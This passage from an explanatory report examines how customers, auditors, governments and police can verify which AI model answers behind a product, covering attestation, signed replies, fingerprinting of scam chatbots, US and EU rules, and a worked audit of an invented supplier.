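| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% slower |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% slower |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

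The 3% figure probably matters most to a busy commercial service, which handles many requests at once and charges by the token. But it comes from a small model on a single GPU, and could be quite different for a model spread across many GPUs.

With hardware attestation, the customer has to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the operator. Someone also has to inspect the serving software, because an approved program could still forward requests to another model. The customer's encrypted connection should end inside the protected environment, or the operator could show customers an attested machine and answer them from a different one.

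Anyone can calculate the right hash for an open model from its public weights, but customers of a closed model have to rely on the developer to say which hash belongs to which version. Cai and colleagues say the main obstacle is that operators have to install suitable hardware and agree to offer attestation.

### Signed replies and proofs of inference

A digital signature would be a simpler solution for relays. The developer's server would sign each reply together with the request and the model's name. The relay would pass the signature on to the customer, who could check it with the developer's public key. If the relay had changed the text or used another company's model, it couldn't produce a valid signature.

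Signing takes very little computation compared with running a large model. But a signature only proves that the developer vouched for the reply, so the customer still has to trust the developer about which model wrote it. In the case Anthropic alleged, Moonshot could have signed Claude's replies as Kimi's, and the signatures would have been valid. A relay that adds a hidden system prompt would also be a problem, because the signed request would no longer match what the customer wrote.

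A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the operator's hardware. The operator publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each reply, the operator supplies a mathematical proof that those weights produced the output from the stated input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues described the extra computation for cryptographic proofs as substantial for large language models, and considered trusted hardware more practical. The customer would have to trust the cryptography, the software that implements it, and whoever says that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. A proof that the right weights ran also doesn't show that the operator used a fair system prompt, unless the proof covers the prompt and the customer can inspect that prompt.

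*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a partial alternative. The operator commits to a record of the model's internal activity for each request, and an auditor later checks a random selection of sessions. The operator must therefore decide what to record before knowing which sessions the auditor will pick.

The auditor examines several positions in each session, with a 1% false positive rate at each. If the errors are independent, checking ten positions in an honest operator's session carries a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of at least one false alarm. One flagged session would therefore be weak evidence against an operator. The method's claims also don't cover sessions without an audit, or operators who fully retrain a substitute to pass the published checks.

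## Public authorities: supplier checks, consumer warnings and scam tracing

Governments have three main reasons to identify the model behind a product: to check what their suppliers use, to protect consumers from false claims, and to trace scams. Querying the product can help with all three, but authorities can often also demand records, which ordinary testers can't do. A fingerprint is usually enough evidence to justify that demand, though authorities can rarely rely on it instead of the records.

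### Chinese models in US federal contracts

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The report's 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also propose a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which would presumably list the models inside a product.

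The report posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. It finds that Chinese models are already widely used in the American economy, but much of this use is hard to track.

The investigation began in April with a letter to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The committees later examined documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash. They could ask the companies directly, so they didn't have to infer which models the products used from the products' answers.

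A narrower ban already exists. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order, published on 20 October, requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. A bill that would ban the use in federal IT systems of all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries had not passed when the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) came out in October.

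The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracking these as a major challenge. The wording clearly includes a product that runs on DeepSeek's weights, but it is less clear whether it includes a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers, or new weights in DeepSeek's published architecture. An agency has to settle this before testing, because a test for inherited weights can miss both unclear cases.

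### What an agency can check with queries

A contractor's statement that it uses no Chinese model is hard to verify, because the agency would have to rule out every Chinese model and every descendant of one. A statement that names the model in use is much easier to check, because the agency only has to compare the product's answers with that model's.

Queries are more useful for some statements than for others:

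| Contractor's statement | What queries can show | Records that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs on a named model | Whether its answers match that model's | Routing logs and invoices |
| Our own model has no Chinese base | A close match is evidence against this, but no match proves little after long further training | Training records, or the weights |
| Fewer than 5% of requests go to a Chinese model | The share among the tester's own requests | Routing logs for all customers |
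| Chinese models run only on American servers | Almost nothing | Hosting contracts and network logs |
| Our staff used no Chinese model for this contract | Nothing, unless the agency can query the tools they used | Software inventories and supplier accounts |

The last row matters because a ban on using these models in "federal contract work" could apply to a contractor's internal tools. If a programmer used Composer 2 to write part of a tax website, the finished website might contain no language model.

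Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports a statement of this kind from Airbnb, which said that its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models and that the few Chinese open models it used ran only through approved US-based providers. An outsider could test Airbnb's public chatbot, but the chatbot might be a small part of the company's AI activity, and its answers wouldn't show where the servers are.

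An agency can make its own tests much stronger by requiring the supplier's cooperation in the contract. The contract could require the supplier to disclose its system prompt and settings, return token counts, announce model changes and allow tests. It could also require hardware attestation, or let an inspector compare the weights with those of suspected base models.

### China's warning about relays

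The clearest official warning about substitution comes from China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, which warned on 8 June 2026 that some relays pass off weak models as strong ones. China Newsweek (2026), in *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？*, reports that the ministry also accused relays of keeping customers' data, selling it to model developers and planting malicious code on customers' devices. As reported there, the ministry didn't say how common substitution is or how it detected the practice.

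The same article describes a relay operator in Shanghai who posted a closure notice in May after spending 37 days in detention for illegally obtaining access to models. The operator was out on bail and expected a conviction. The case concerned how the relay got its access to models, so it isn't an example of enforcement against substitution.

Illicit access is probably easier to prosecute than model substitution, because police can show it with account records and payments, while a substitution case would need evidence of which model answered each customer. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that bypassing a foreign platform's access controls may count as intruding into a computer system under Chinese law. Shao said a medium-sized operator, with monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users, would likely face three to seven years in prison. Shao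 also listed swapped models and inflated token counts among the common tricks.

For some customers, malicious code may be a greater danger than a weaker model. Liu Hanzhi, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told the magazine that a study of more than 400 relays found nine injecting malicious code. Liu also saw relays whose response formats and error messages differed from the official ones, but said this doesn't necessarily mean anything is wrong.

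### What the EU and the US require companies to disclose

The EU's AI Act doesn't give a chatbot's users a right to know which model is behind it. Its main duties to disclose information about models fall on the providers of general-purpose models, under Article 53:

| Who receives the information | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation, including how the provider trained and tested the model |
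| Companies that want to build the model into their own products | The model's capabilities and limits, architecture, number of parameters, licence and other details needed for integration |
| The public | A summary of the training content |

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

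The Act's list of information for companies doesn't expressly include the name of a base model, but the voluntary code of practice has a documentation form on which providers name any earlier models they modified. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2 would be well above that threshold.

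Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it does not require them to name the model. A company that names the wrong model may still break consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics, and a chatbot's model could well be one if the seller advertises it.

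In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims under its general consumer protection powers. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent tests had found 53% accuracy on general text. That case was about the detector's performance, but the FTC could use test results in much the same way against a company that advertised one model and served another.

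### Identifying the model in a scam conversation

Police investigating an online scam usually have even less to work with than a customer does. They may not know who the operator is, and unusual questions could reveal the investigation. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) studies what an investigator can learn from ordinary conversation alone.

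A small Qwen model acted as a "detective" and chatted with other models about 70 subjects, such as returning a faulty appliance or persuading a friend to join a charity run. The other models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes of GPT-OSS, and another copy of the same Qwen model. Each ran under 40 system prompts, made up of 20 originals and 20 variants of five of those originals. This produced 240,000 conversations, each with a known model and system prompt.

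A simple classifier then identified the base model from word frequencies, short runs of characters, punctuation and sentence lengths. It was right about 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It had the most trouble distinguishing the two GPT-OSS models, mistaking the smaller for the larger in 5% of conversations.

This result is less impressive than it looks. The classifier only had to choose among six models, all from 2025 or earlier, and a real scammer might use a different one. White and colleagues also tested it by repeatedly setting aside a fifth of the conversations, so the test and training conversations probably shared system prompts and subjects. LLMmap's original test was harder in this respect because it used new prompts.

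Knowing the base model doesn't narrow down the suspects much, because millions of people use the same few models. But if the model is closed, identifying it may help an investigator decide which developer to ask for account records.

### Recognising a shared system prompt

A system prompt is more specific to one operator than the model is. If two scam accounts use the same model and the same system prompt, the same group may be running both.

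White and colleagues first tried to identify the prompt from a known list. A classifier could tell two prompts apart 97% of the time on average for GPT-4.1-nano, but only 78% of the time for the smaller GPT-OSS model. When choosing among 20 prompts, the better of two classifiers had an accuracy between 20% and 63%. The method also requires roughly 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which an investigator won't have for a scammer's secret instructions.

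White and colleagues' second method only decides whether two conversations come from the same agent, meaning the same model and system prompt. A neural network compares the two sets of replies and scores how likely they are to match. The researchers trained it on pairs from 15 prompts and tested it on five new ones. In each test pair, both conversations were about the same subject and came from the same base model, so the network couldn't use a difference in models to tell them apart.

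With several pairs from the same two agents, the investigator can combine the scores:

| Pairs of conversations | AUC | Matches found, usual cut-off | False matches, usual cut-off | Matches found, 1% false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 75% | 39% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 88% | 39% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 92% | 36% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 96% | 38% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 99% | 41% | 90% |

The false match rates at the usual cut-off can be calculated from the paper's balanced accuracy and recall. They barely change as the number of conversations grows, so collecting more evidence helps protect innocent people only if the investigator also makes the cut-off stricter.

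The last column may be too optimistic. Another set of cut-offs in the paper finds only 76% of matches with 50 pairs, even though it allows 7.3% false matches. The two sets probably combine the scores differently. An investigator would need to test the chosen cut-off on known cases before relying on it.

An auditor can realistically hold fifty conversations with a public chatbot, but White and colleagues suggest three to five for a scammer who rarely replies. At a 1% false match rate, an investigator with five pairs would find less than half of the real matches. The same rate would also produce many false links in a large investigation, because comparing 1,000 unrelated accounts with one another takes 499,500 comparisons, and about 5,000 of those would be false matches.

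Most changes to the conversations had little effect on the method's performance. New subjects, a different detective, other sampling settings and missing punctuation each lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. When another model paraphrased every reply, the AUC fell by 0.10, but combining ten pairs brought it back to 0.94. Short conversations were a bigger problem. In one test, the AUC was 0.87 with three turns but 0.69 with only the first.

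### Airline chatbots and suspected scammers

White and colleagues then tried the matching method on five airlines' public chatbots, with 50 conversations for each. They removed the airlines' names, changed the destinations and flight details, and left out the first turn. The AUC was 0.87 with one piece of conversation from each side and 0.93 with 50. Differences in the airlines' policies may have helped, since a baggage rule can identify an airline.

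The scam test used 411 conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers, mostly on Bluesky. The AUC was 0.96 at first, but many scammers had sent the same scripted messages to several people. After White and colleagues removed these, it fell to 0.81. (The paper's introduction gives 0.87.)

In this test, a correct match meant both conversations came from the same account. Nobody outside the scam knew whether the accounts shared a system prompt, or which model they used. Some of the suspected scammers may have been people following a script. A match could still be useful to the police, but it would be evidence of a shared source of text, not necessarily a shared AI agent.

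White and colleagues treat a shared prompt and model as a good proxy for a shared criminal organisation. That seems too strong as a general rule, because criminals can sell or copy prompts, and one group can use many prompts. A match is a good reason to compare the accounts' payment details, login records and phone numbers, which could show who controls the accounts.

### An audit of an invented supplier

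The same caution applies to an audit of a government supplier. Suppose an invented company, Harbour Desk, sells an agency an assistant that answers staff questions about pensions. It states that every answer comes from Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model from Google, without further training. The agency could proceed as follows:

1. **State the claim.** The agency writes down exactly what it will test: "Unmodified Gemma-4-31B-it writes every answer from this endpoint." It leaves questions about server locations to a separate document check.
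2. **Obtain a reference.** It runs Google's public weights on its own machine, with Harbour Desk's system prompt and settings. It also builds a control, a second assistant known to run Gemma, to see how often the test accuses an honest product.
3. **Fix the thresholds beforehand.** The plan is to send 200 pension questions a day for five days, plus 30 varied texts for comparing token counts. A day fails if the answers differ by more than 95% of honest runs do. Three failed days count as a mismatch. The agency publishes a hash of the plan before sending the first question.
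4. **Repeat over several days.** Staff send the questions from their ordinary accounts at different hours, which makes it harder for the supplier to recognise the audit and send it to a better model.
5. **Record missing data as missing.** On Wednesday, 70 requests time out. The plan requires at least 180 answers for a day to count, so Wednesday is neither a pass nor a fail.
6. **Grade the conclusion.** Monday passes, but Tuesday, Thursday and Friday fail. On those three days most token counts fit Gemma's tokenizer, while a few fit only Qwen's. The agency records strong evidence that a second model, probably from the Qwen family, wrote some of the answers. Without the token counts it would have recorded only an unexplained difference.
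7. **Allow "cannot say".** If the control had failed too, or if timeouts had ruined three days, the agency would have recorded that it couldn't tell. It would not have counted this as a pass.
8. **Hear the operator.** The agency sends Harbour Desk the questions, answers and times, and asks for its routing logs. Harbour Desk finds that its backup server, which takes over at busy times, was running a Qwen model. According to the logs, that server answered 12% of the week's requests.

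Harbour Desk's statement was therefore false for about one request in eight, which gives the agency grounds to demand a correction. The agency would need more evidence to accuse the company of fraud, because the logs don't show whether anyone there knew the statement was false.

If an honest product had an independent 5% chance of failing each daily test, it would fail three or more of five tests in about one audit in 860. But an undisclosed setting could make an honest product fail every day, so the control and the supplier's reply matter more than the number of daily tests.

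### Terms of use that forbid probing

Terms of use often forbid automated queries or attempts to discover what a service is built from. A government agency can avoid this problem by putting a right to test in the contract. Journalists and researchers usually can't, so they may lose their accounts or face a legal claim if they run tests.

Breaking terms of use isn't necessarily a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal district court held that researchers who planned to break websites' terms to test for discrimination would not violate the main federal computer crime law just by doing so. Other courts, in the US or abroad, may rule differently.

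Testers can limit the harm. In the airline study, White and colleagues used the public web pages, entered fictitious customer details, made no real bookings and kept the number of queries low. They warn that unusual system prompts could help someone identify the people behind personalised chatbots, and recommend that testers limit themselves to public commercial services and cases of suspected large-scale abuse.

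### Proof, or a reason to demand records

A supplier can lose a contract and its reputation over a false accusation, even if a hidden prompt or a changed setting caused the suspicious answers. The risk of a false accusation is highest when an agency screens many suppliers and most are honest. An agency should therefore let the supplier respond before publishing its name or imposing a penalty.

Courts also need to weigh a match together with the other evidence. Suppose a test matches 90% of pairs of scam accounts that share an agent and wrongly matches 1% of pairs that don't. If investigators put the chance that two accounts share an agent at one in 1,000 before the test, a match raises it to only about 8%. If other evidence had already raised the chance to 50%, a match raises it to about 99%.

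In American federal courts, a judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has a known error rate and whether other experts accept it. Most model fingerprints have error rates from laboratory tests, but a defendant could fairly point out that the product had a different prompt, a newer model or an unknown host. A fingerprint could contribute a lot to a civil case, which usually requires only that a claim is more likely true than not, but on its own it would be a weak basis for a criminal conviction.

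Using a fingerprint as grounds for demanding records is much easier to justify. An honest supplier can clear itself with routing logs and invoices, which an inspector can review under a confidentiality agreement if they contain trade secrets. A dishonest supplier could forge its logs, so the agency should check them against the test results and the hosting company's records. In a scam case the operator won't cooperate, so investigators would have to seek records from the platforms, banks and hosting companies instead.

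A contract between the agency and the supplier can also require the product to pass a particular test. A failure can then be a breach even if the agency doesn't prove which model was running. Both sides need to agree on the test's reference, settings and error rate before they sign.
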